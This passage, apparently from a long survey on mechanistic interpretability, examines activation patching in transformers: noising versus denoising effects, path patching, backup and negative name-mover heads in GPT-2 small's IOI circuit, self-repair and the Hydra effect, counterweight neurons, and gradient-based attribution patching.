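The methods agree on every possible run of this network and differ only in how they assign the 2 units that M2 produces from its two inputs. The last row is the most informative for interpretability because it shows that these units depend on both inputs together, while the other rows assign them to one mediator by convention.

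### Does the residual stream create a recanting witness?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that a transformer's residual stream guarantees a recanting witness for every mediator. This is nearly right as a description of the graph. The stream entering a component's layer depends on the prompt, and it both feeds the component and bypasses it. The only exceptions are first-layer components, because the stream they share with their bypass is the token embedding, which just re-encodes the prompt.

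If this graph described a patient, we could not identify the effect through the component. ViCBiostat (2020), an Australian biostatistics centre, explains in its slides that natural effects rest on interventions nobody could perform, unless the treatment can be split into parts that act through separate pathways. In a network, we can perform one of these interventions with a noising patch, because the bypass carries the clean stream while the component responds to the corrupted one.

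Most of the other obstacles to identification disappear as well. The researcher chooses the prompts, so nothing confounds the treatment. The code specifies the order of the components and rules out hidden common causes. Researchers can easily compute the correlation that Daniel and colleagues had to guess, because every prompt pair provides both values of M1. The cross-world assumption would probably be false in a network, since the same sentences determine both the component's activation and how the later layers respond to it, but researchers don't need the assumption because they can compute the patched run for each pair.

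The recanting witness doesn't cause the interaction between a component and its bypass either. Suppose a stream W carries the prompt's signal, M copies W, and the output is W + M. W is a recanting witness, but noising and denoising M both give an effect of 1, so INT is zero. In the AND example, the prompt can feed M and N separately, so there is no recanting witness, but INT is 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' formula for INT does not depend on a recanting witness, so their measurements remain valid even though this part of their motivation is weaker than it looks.

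Some network studies still face an identification problem, because they have no matched input to take activations from. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, explain a network's decisions in terms of human concepts, such as "has yellow belly" for a bird classifier. They leave the original network unchanged and train a new module that turns the network's last hidden layer into one vector per concept. The module computes an answer from those vectors alone. Two photographs rarely differ only in belly colour, so they train a generative model to supply the missing vectors, and they adapt interventional effects, including the leftover term.

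The module's training also penalises any gap between the effect of switching on all the concepts together and the sum of the effects of switching on each one alone. This discourages interaction in the new module, but it gives no information about interactions inside the original network. Even in the module, positive and negative interactions could cancel and leave no gap to penalise.

### Path patching computes the path-specific effect

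Path patching (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) computes path-specific effects. It works because each component in a transformer reads a sum of earlier outputs. To change only the connection from M1 to M2, a researcher subtracts M1's clean output from M2's input and adds M1's corrupted output. Every other component still receives M1's clean output.

To corrupt only the path through M1 and then M2, the researcher does three runs:

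1. Run the corrupted prompt and save M1's output.
2. Run the clean prompt with that output patched into M2's input only, and save what M2 produces.
3. Run the clean prompt again with M2 set to the saved value and M1 left clean.

If there are components between M1 and M2, they must still receive M1's clean output in the second run. Otherwise, M1's corrupted output could also reach M2 through them, and the result would include the effects of those indirect paths.

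The third run gives Y(a, M1(a), M2(a, M1(a′))), in which M1 is clean on one path and corrupted on the other. Gao and colleagues use this expression as their example of a quantity that data cannot identify. In the made-up network it equals 2, so corrupting the path removes 2 of the 4 units.

If the researcher starts from the corrupted prompt and makes only this path clean, the output stays at 0 because M2 receives the clean signal from M1 but not from the prompt. Path patching, like ordinary patching, can therefore give different answers in the two directions. The result depends on the state of every other path, and even a small network has far too many paths to test every combination of states. In GPT-2 small, a signal can pass through one of 12 heads or none at each of 12 layers, which gives about 2 × 10¹³ routes without counting the MLPs or the different token positions.

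Statisticians often keep the other paths at their baseline values, which corresponds to denoising in patching. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this convention when they describe the denoising effect as the effect that flows exclusively through the component. The word "exclusively" is misleading, because the noising effect follows the same paths through the component.

Daniel and colleagues defend the baseline convention with the example of a new drug, whose effects are easiest to interpret when everything else stays as it would be under the standard treatment. If the question is what a path contributes while the model is doing the task, the clean state is the more natural background, so this reasoning does not favour denoising in a typical circuit study.

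## Why can a component that matters look unimportant?

A noising patch tests whether the model needs a component while everything else works normally. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed much the same test for causes, in which one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Philosophers have long known of real causes that fail this test. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers adopted the test without accounting for its known problems, and so miss components in predictable ways.

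### Two rocks and a boulder

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw counts as a cause under the test. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it has the same structure as the OR rule.

In preemption, one cause acts, and a backup would act only if that cause failed. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, so Billy's hits nothing. If Suzy had missed, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle.

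The last story comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and lives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and lived because of ducking, but would also have lived if the boulder had never moved. This kind of dependence is not transitive. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A.

We can treat each story as a small network to see what patching would find. In the clean run the children throw and the boulder rolls, and in the corrupted run neither happens. The output is 1 if the bottle breaks or the hiker lives.

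| Case | Component | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Loss when both are noised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | Suzy's hit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Overdetermination | Billy's hit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Preemption | Suzy's hit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Preemption | Billy's hit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-transitive chain | Boulder | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-transitive chain | Ducking | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Mueller endorses Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions. As the table shows, this solves overdetermination, because denoising finds both rocks, but not preemption. Billy's rock misses in the clean run, so copying its clean value into another run does nothing.

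Mueller also suggests forcing high activations into inactive components. That would reveal Billy, but it would also pick out any component able to produce the answer, including ones that would never do so on this prompt.

According to Mueller, ordinary ablation finds the first cause in a case of preemption and misses only the backup. That is true if the backup compensates only partly, but if it compensates fully, as in the table, noising misses Suzy's hit too. A researcher can still find Suzy's hit by noising it while keeping Billy's rock from hitting in its place.

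Mueller argues that the problem remains even though neural networks produce graded effects. Suppose either of two neurons can push a later neuron close to its maximum. When both are active, removing either one alone barely changes the later neuron, so a researcher who keeps only components whose effects exceed some threshold will drop both. Some kinds of information may be stored redundantly more often than others, in which case these omissions would bias the researcher's picture of the model.

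It is less certain how often this happens. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each remains detectable. Aghilar and colleagues later measured an overlap between duplicate-token and induction heads that comes close, but it is partial. The backup heads in the IOI circuit provided better evidence for preemption.

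### Causes that stop short of the output

Dependence is transitive under fairly strict conditions. Mueller cites Joseph Halpern's result that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A when every path from A to C runs through B and A can set B to any value B can take. A row of billiard balls meets these conditions, but a neuron or attention head rarely does, because many other components influence B and many paths go around it.

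Mueller illustrates the consequences with Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list from "3" to "4". Samuel Marks and colleagues had mapped this behaviour using features, which are interpretable directions in activation space found by a separately trained network. One feature in layer 3 represented succession, the step from one number to the next. It had no incoming connections in their circuit because their method kept only features that affected the final answer.

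Mueller reran the same search using that feature's activation, instead of the answer, as the outcome. The new circuit showed how the model builds the feature. Features in the earliest layer detect particular numbers, those in the next layer detect sequences of numbers, and those in the layer after that detect increasing sequences. A parallel chain starts with commas and narrows to commas in lists of numbers.

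The search also found features for citations in square brackets, which probably reflect the texts in the dataset more than how the model counts. Mueller therefore sees a trade-off. Keeping only components that affect the output gives low recall, meaning that the method finds a small share of the relevant parts, but keeping every local cause makes the explanation too long to understand. Mueller recommends keeping the local causes that most shorten the description of the behaviour, and using varied data to filter out incidental ones. Someone who only wants to edit or prune the model may need only the components that affect the output.

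The Pythia example is good evidence that the original circuit left out important steps, but weaker evidence of non-transitivity. For example, a number detector might supply a tenth of the succession feature's activation, and the feature might supply a tenth of the answer's logit. The detector would then contribute 1% of the logit, which most thresholds would exclude, even though the chain is transitive.

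### How the backup heads came to light

Wang and colleagues first found the name movers in GPT-2 small with path patching. They changed each head's output only along routes to the answer that pass through no other head, so later heads could not respond. This is like noising Suzy's hit while holding Billy's rock still.

"Interpretability in the Wild" found several copies of each type of head in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, so it checked for more by knocking out all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. The paper then repeated the path patching with those heads still knocked out and labelled the eight heads with the largest direct effects "backup name movers".

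Most of these heads were already active before the knockout. In the intact model, four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Two of the eight, L9H0 and L9H7, cannot have responded to the knockout. They are in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third, so they read the residual stream before any name mover has written to it.

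Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the hand-off while developing a method for finding such heads. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose in steps from +0.57 to +1.68 as more name movers were removed. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two separate removals, a positive cross-interaction. When the backups were held at their original outputs, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

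In the intact model, the backups contribute +0.57 to the logit difference, more than a fifth of the total. The group therefore shows both overdetermination, because its members already support the answer, and preemption, because some of them support it more when the name movers fail.

The discovery led Wang and colleagues to propose a stricter test for circuits, called completeness. A complete circuit should match the full model, and should still match it after researchers remove any set of the circuit's heads from both. If the model has two routes joined by an OR and the circuit includes only one, the circuit fails this test, because removing that route disables the circuit while the model still works. The IOI circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, or 87%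 of the original logit difference, so the model probably has other routes that the circuit lacks.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the model's highest-scoring next token.

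"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit, with all other layers unchanged. They also replaced the layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts and let the later layers recompute. This gives a noising effect, which they call the total effect. They expected it to be at least as large as the direct effect, because corrupting a layer can also disrupt the layers after it, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

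Two kinds of change in later layers explained the difference. In the example prompts, attention layer 20 added more to the preferred token's logit after the researchers corrupted an earlier attention layer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

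The compensation was most regular at attention layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit against the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. But almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLPs lowering the logit less, and very little came from other attention layers replacing the lost heads.

McGrath and colleagues separate these two mechanisms in a toy model. A component outputs x, which normally equals the input u, and a later part adds f to give y = x + f.

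- **Erasure:** f = −x, so y is always 0.
- **Self-repair:** f is 0 while x is intact and u otherwise, so y is always u.

Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both cases, so a researcher who looks only at the output cannot tell them apart.

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla also compensates, but DeepMind trained it without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training itself may occasionally break components, which would reward a network for working without them.

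### Self-repair for single heads on ordinary text

Whole layers are large components, and removing one is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

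If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair was measured mainly on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all self-repair, and they identified two that contribute to it.

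#### Rescaling by LayerNorm

The final normalisation step (LayerNorm) divides the residual stream by its overall size, S. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream to a smaller size S′, so the division enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale appears to repair more than half of the drop, even though no later component has responded. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, replacing its activations with activations from other text raised S/S′ above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens, and setting the head to zero did so on all of them.

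Rushing and Nanda estimate LayerNorm's contribution to self-repair at about 30%, but they describe this figure in two ways. In their results, it is 30% of the head's direct effect, after they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%. In their introduction and discussion, it is up to 30% of the self-repair. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a self-repair of 0.3, LayerNorm's contribution would be 0.15 by the first description and at most 0.09 by the second. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

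LayerNorm probably matters less in IOI studies because the first term in the formula is proportional to the outcome, which in these studies is a logit difference of about 3, much smaller than a typical logit for a correct token. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of the increase in their effects.

#### Anti-erasure neurons

The other mechanism is the erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in MLP layers. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and they found that a few neurons at a time account for much of it. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active of these neurons made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40%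 of the cases they examined.

No overall share of self-repair is reported for anti-erasure neurons. The contributions of the top few can add up to more than the net total, because many other neurons change slightly in both directions and largely cancel out. The neurons also differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most active on more than 16% of the tokens.

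### Is it repair, or opposition that was there all along?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single main explanation. In their view, later components, which they call counterweights, oppose an important component all the time, and ablating that component merely releases the opposition.

Ahmad and colleagues run their main experiments on four instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judge whether a statement is true or false, and each true statement is paired with a false one that differs in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the effect of changing the statement. The researchers call these neurons the core.

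Instead of removing the core, they moved it in steps along a scale, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has its activation on the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. They call each position a dose. At each dose they measured how much a later component r supported the right answer, by swapping r's activation for its value on the partner statement and recording the loss. They found that the result was close to a straight line:

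E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is r's contribution when the core carries no information about the answer, and γ measures how r responds to the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ passes the core's signal on. For example, one neuron in Gemma opposes the core both in the normal model and after the core is fully swapped. In the normal model, it lowered the score of the right answer by 1.42 on true statements. After the swap, when the core favours the wrong answer, the neuron raised that score by 0.47.

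Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. The alignment between a component's input weights and the core's output weights predicted which components would respond most strongly, but not the direction of their response. This alignment predicted the components' contributions in the normal model about equally well, so it is not specific evidence about γ.

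A counterweight can look like a backup. In a made-up example, a core component outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later component subtracts 0.4 times the core's output, so the clean output is 0.6. Removing the core lowers the output by 0.6 although its direct effect is 1, which gives a self-repair score of 0.4. But the later component follows the same rule before and after the removal, and INT for the core is zero because the network is linear.

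The cross-interaction (xINT) between the two is +0.4, the same sign as for two redundant components, so a positive xINT is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems. In the Greater-Than circuit, the positive xINT for MLP1 and MLP2 could also arise if MLP2 subtracts part of what MLP1 writes.

#### Counterweights in the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small. They used the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core and ran 300 pairs of prompts with the names swapped. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest by far was L10H7, a negative name mover, with a slope of −0.886. Earlier work had shown that this head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so it suppresses "Mary" less when the name movers stop promoting "Mary".

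The backup heads responded much more weakly. The steepest slope among them was −0.127, for L11H2, and the slopes for L10H1 and L10H6 were indistinguishable from zero. The counterweight account therefore explains L10H7 well, but it explains less about the heads that gave rise to the idea of backups.

### What would tell a backup from a counterweight?

A true backup should do nothing until the main component has lost enough of its signal, then switch on, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion from the first small loss. Comparing only the intact and ablated states cannot distinguish them, because a counterweight can also look inactive in the intact model. For example, one neuron in Mistral has a contribution of its own of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093. On the fitted line, it contributes almost nothing in the normal model and 0.095 when the core is neutral, so in an ordinary ablation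 study it would appear to have switched on.

Intermediate doses are the right kind of evidence, but the results from Ahmad and colleagues are consistent with both readings. Their straight lines describe averages over hundreds of prompts. If a component switches on suddenly, but at a different dose for each prompt, its average response can still be a straight line. Even for the averages, a curve predicted the responses at intermediate doses clearly better than a straight line did, and Ahmad and colleagues say their test does not distinguish a straight line from other smooth shapes. Plotting the response for each prompt separately, with closely spaced doses near the normal state, would be more decisive.

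How they disturbed the name movers also matters. Shifting a head's output from "Mary" towards "John" changes which name it copies, but the head still copies a name. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a head that completes a task may also write a signal that the task is done, and that later heads take over the task when this signal is missing. They found that the backup heads begin to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. If the backups respond to a missing signal, swapping names might never trigger them. A researcher could test this by gradually shifting all three name movers towards their outputs on pABC prompts, which contain neither name.

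The same caution applies to LayerNorm. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that it explains at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, but swapping the core does not shrink the residual stream the way deleting a component does. They accept that LayerNorm can matter more in ordinary ablations, so their figure does not contradict the 30% reported by Rushing and Nanda. They also do not rule out components that have almost no connection to the core in the normal model and act only after an ablation. Because they chose components whose outputs relate to words like "true" and "false", their 52 counterweights do not show how common counterweights are in general.

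Strengthening the main component would also help distinguish a counterweight from an idle backup. A counterweight should oppose the component more than usual, while an idle backup would have no contribution to reduce. Rushing and Nanda did something similar in GPT-2 medium by adding the output of one head, L21H1, back into the stream it reads. The head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount they added. The counterweight account predicts this kind of graded response in a model with nothing removed, but the result shows one head responding to its own output. Nobody has yet reported the same test on the name movers and their backups.

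## What do interactions reveal in the IOI circuit?

Wang and colleagues identified the role of each group of heads in the IOI circuit before anyone had measured interactions, so the circuit is a test of whether interaction values reflect those roles. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs. Each corrupted prompt kept its partner's template but had three unrelated names (pABC). Four heads show how much a component's score can differ between the two patching directions.

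| Head | Group | Denoising effect (PIE) | PIE rank | Noising effect (NIE) | NIE rank | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | 1 | +0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | +1.214 | 1 | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | 19 | +1.082 | 2 | +1.062 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 | +0.365 |

Rank 1 is the most helpful head and rank 144 is the most harmful. A researcher who only denoised would conclude that L9H9 is the most important head in the model and that L8H6 is slightly harmful, while one who only noised would rank L8H6 first.

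### Three patterns

**Compensation.** L9H9 has a negative INT because it matters less when the rest of the network is working normally. Patching only its clean output into a pABC run restores 70% of the total effect, but corrupting it in a clean run has an effect of only 0.294. L9H6, another name mover, is more extreme. Its denoising effect is +1.085, but its noising effect is −0.473, which means that corrupting it improves the model's answer even though the head copies the correct name.

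McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) give part of the explanation in *Copy Suppression*, which studies L10H7 on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, L10H7 attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it suppresses a second "love", which helps "war" become the top prediction. They estimate that this behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the output.

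In a clean IOI run, corrupting L9H9 weakens the prediction of "Mary", so L10H7 suppresses "Mary" less, which offsets part of the drop. In a pABC run, L10H7 has no earlier "Mary" to attend to, so a restored L9H9 can raise the logit of "Mary" without L10H7 suppressing it as usual. This would make L9H9's denoising effect larger than its noising effect. I infer this explanation of INT from how L10H7 works, and nobody has tested it.

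Other heads compensate too. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the eight backup heads supplied only about half the compensation. The other 133 heads together contributed 1.17 more than before. They include the negative name movers, which McDougall and colleagues credit with 39% of the compensation in a similar experiment.

**Dependence on context.** The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads have denoising effects near zero and positive INTs. L5H5's signal helps little in a pABC run, where the name movers have neither "Mary" nor "John" to copy. The S-inhibition heads show the same pattern, but their denoising effects are slightly larger, up to +0.25.

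The negative name movers lower the right answer's score in both directions, but by less in a clean run. McDougall and colleagues found that when L10H7 is missing, the other negative name mover, L11H10, takes over some of the suppression because "Mary" is then still a strong prediction. This likely explains L10H7's smaller effect in a clean run, where removing it raises the score less than the head's own output would suggest.

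L11H10 itself has an INT of only +0.021. It is in the last layer, so only one MLP and the final normalisation can respond to it. The circuit's other two heads in that layer, L11H2 and L11H9, have INTs within 0.02 of zero.

### Each ranking misses different heads

Adding up the published values by group shows where each direction places the credit.

| Group | Heads | Sum of denoising effects | Sum of noising effects |
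|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | +4.48 | +0.20 |
| Backup name mover | 8 | +1.07 | +0.45 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | −2.46 | −2.08 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | +0.56 | +3.67 |
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token | 9 | −0.13 | +3.42 |

These are sums of single-head scores, so they omit the cross-interactions that patching a whole group would include. Under denoising, the three name movers sum to more than the total effect of 3.68, and the nine heads in the bottom row sum to slightly below zero. Under noising, the name movers' scores are close to zero, and the heads that guide them account for most of the effect.

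Vaidyanathan and colleagues emphasise that noising ranks the four backup heads that behave most like name movers lower than denoising does. L10H10, L10H6, L10H1 and L9H0 rank 4th, 5th, 6th and 12th by denoising, but 20th, 15th, 21st and 128th by noising. Keeping the top 26 heads by noising, to match the size of the published circuit, would exclude only L9H0 of these four. The more serious loss is L9H6, which ranks 2nd by denoising but 142nd by noising.

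Denoising misses heads at the other end of the circuit. Its top 26 heads include only one of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads (L5H5), whereas the top 26 under noising include all nine. Denoising also leaves out L8H6, which ranks first under noising.

The top 26 heads by noising include 19 of the circuit's heads, and the top 26 by denoising include 14. Only three of the circuit's heads are missing from both lists: the two negative name movers and L11H2. All three have negative scores in both directions, so ranking heads by the absolute size of their effects would make them easier to find. That would also move L9H6 up to 9th by noising, but this name mover would still appear to work against the right answer because its score is negative.

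### Interactions between pairs and groups

To find out which other heads lie behind a head's INT, Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised heads together and calculated their cross-interactions (xINT).

Pairing each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads gives 36 cross-interactions. All were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The strongest was between L8H6 and L5H5. Corrupting L5H5 reduces performance by 1.08 when L8H6 is intact but by only 0.58 when L8H6 is also corrupted, which is consistent with L8H6 passing on part of L5H5's signal.

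A simple linear relay could also produce these negative values, but it could not produce L5H5's unequal scores of 1.08 and 0.02 in the two directions. So there must be a nonlinear step somewhere after L5H5. That step could be in L8H6, but it is more likely in the name movers, because their output depends on both the position signal and the two names.

Aghilar and colleagues also found strong synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads. They report that L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11 had almost no effect when mean-ablated alone but had substantial pairwise effects. The two studies' results differ for L4H11, which ranks 7th by noising in the pABC experiment, with an effect of 0.451.

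The S-inhibition heads interact differently with the negative name movers: all eight pairs have positive cross-interactions, from +0.112 to +0.630. With L8H6 corrupted, the noising effect of L10H7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62, and that of L11H10 from −0.83 to −0.41. Copy suppression would explain this. Without L8H6, the name movers probably promote "Mary" less strongly, which leaves less for the negative heads to suppress.

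L5H5 and L10H7 therefore both have a positive INT, but their cross-interactions with the same S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. The INT values alone do not distinguish these relationships.

L10H7's noising effect changes even more when all three name movers are corrupted, going from −1.25 to +0.27, so a head that normally hurts the answer now helps. Wang and colleagues saw the same reversal in their knockout experiment. This may be because "John" becomes the stronger prediction on some prompts once the name movers stop promoting "Mary", and L10H7 then suppresses "John" instead.

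*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) provides an independent test with 128 pairs of names, four sentence frames and both name orders. Mean-ablating the two negative name movers alone improved the model's score by 2.27, but ablating them together with the three name movers improved it by only 0.14. The interaction between name movers and negative name movers ranked first among the interactions between name movers, backups and negative name movers.

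### A negative INT does not show what a head backs up

The four backup heads that resemble name movers all have negative INTs. They may duplicate the name movers' function, in which case they should matter more when the name movers are corrupted. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by noising each backup head with the name movers intact and again with all three corrupted. The difference between the two effects is the head's xINT with the name movers.

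| Head | Normal behaviour | INT | Noising effect, name movers intact | Noising effect, name movers corrupted | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | −0.368 | +0.113 | +0.098 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | −0.146 | +0.110 | +0.127 | +0.017 |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | −0.132 | +0.177 | +0.274 | +0.097 |
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
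| L10H2 | Copies both names | −0.074 | +0.052 | +0.312 | +0.260 |
| L11H2 | Favours the first "John" | +0.002 | −0.359 | +0.237 | +0.596 |
| L11H9 | Copies both names | +0.015 | +0.045 | +0.111 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | Attends to the second "John" | +0.181 | +0.336 | +0.364 | +0.028 |

Three of the four heads that resemble name movers barely respond. This is expected for L9H0, which computes its output before it could read any name mover's output. L10H10 and L10H1 are better tests because they can read the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9. L10H10 has the most negative INT of all eight backups, yet its xINT with the name movers is indistinguishable from zero.

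The largest response comes from L11H2, whose INT is also indistinguishable from zero. This head normally lowers the right answer's score, but raises it when the name movers are corrupted. L11H2 and L10H2 together account for about 80% of the sum of the eight cross-interactions, and neither normally behaves like a name mover.

This can happen because the four runs in the definition of INT use only two outputs from a head, its output on the clean prompt and its output on the corrupted prompt. They don't include a backup's response, which is a third output that the head produces on the clean prompt when the name movers have failed.

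INT therefore depends on how later components use a head's output, whereas xINT with an earlier head also captures changes in the output itself. Almost no components come after L11H2, so its INT is close to zero however strongly it responds to the name movers. L10H10's negative INT may come from later components such as L11H10, which can suppress the name that L10H10 promotes.

Gong and colleagues also ranked 141 heads by how much their effects grew after the name movers were removed. Only four of the eight labelled backup heads were in the top eight, and six were in the top 20.

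The near-zero values may still depend on how the researchers disabled the name movers. Gong and colleagues removed the heads' outputs entirely by setting them to zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced them with outputs from pABC prompts, where the name movers probably still copy some name. McDougall and colleagues found that most backup heads hardly respond when only the "Mary" direction is missing from the name movers' output, so they must depend on something else in it. If that something indicates that a name has been copied, pABC outputs would still contain it and the backups would stay inactive. Running the group test with both kinds of replacement on the same prompts would show whether the choice of replacement matters.

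### Limits of the case study

Vaidyanathan and colleagues could match interaction patterns to roles because the heads already had role labels. From the numbers alone, they would have misjudged the roles of some heads. L9H7, a backup, has a small positive denoising effect and a larger noising effect, much like the S-inhibition head L7H3. L11H2 has two nearly equal negative scores, like the negative name mover L11H10, although it starts to help when the name movers fail.

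The head labels are also somewhat uncertain. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads using a 2% threshold that they call arbitrary. Gong and colleagues later identified two more heads, L11H1 and L11H6, that look like dormant backups.

GPT-2 small is also small, and its heads fall into unusually clear groups. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some heads that directly influenced the answer did not attend to the two names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that when a function is spread over many components, each interaction value would mix several relationships and be hard to interpret.

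The patterns also depend on the pABC prompts. With swapped names, none of the four induction heads is in the top 26 of the noising ranking, not even L5H5, which ranks second with pABC prompts. "Dependence on context" therefore describes a head's behavior in a particular comparison rather than a fixed property of the head.

Finally, the effects vary widely across prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect exceeds the absolute value of its mean. This matters less for heads like L4H11, whose mean is so close to zero that even a tiny spread exceeds it, than for L10H0, a name mover with a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of about 1.05. The published confidence intervals imply that INT also varies by more than its own mean for 16 of the 26 heads, including L10H7. A head's average pattern may not hold on a given prompt.

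Some of this variation is systematic. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate IOI circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly and found that the circuits clustered by prompt format. An average INT may therefore combine values from several circuits. Calculating it separately for each template and name order would show how much of the spread comes from this mixing.

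## Do gradient-based shortcuts detect interactions?

Exact patching takes a separate run for each component. This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections between components in the same model. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, according to *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), and each would need its own run for every prompt pair.

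Attribution patching (AtP), which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all of these effects at once. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the output Y changes when an activation changes slightly:

estimated effect of M = [M(a) − M(a′)] · ∂Y/∂M

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives ∂Y/∂M for every component in a single backward pass, so a whole sweep takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for connections by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input.

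Kramár and colleagues recommend using AtP as a filter and then patching the highest-ranked components exactly. This catches components that AtP overestimates, but misses those that AtP wrongly ranks too low to be patched.

### A saturated component

A gradient describes the output's slope at one point, and a patch can move the activation a long way from there. Suppose M outputs 8 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the bypass contributes −2 on both, and the later layers compute

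Y = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = M − 2

This S-shaped curve is nearly flat at both ends. Corrupting M in the clean run lowers z from 6 to −2 and Y from 0.998 to 0.119, an effect of 0.88. At z = 6 the slope is only 0.0025, so AtP estimates the effect as 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. A researcher who ranked components by this estimate would probably discard M.

Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key in an attention head changes, the attention weight on its position follows exactly this curve. In their tests, many of the components that AtP underrated were keys and queries whose patches greatly changed the attention weights.

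### Which run supplies the gradient?

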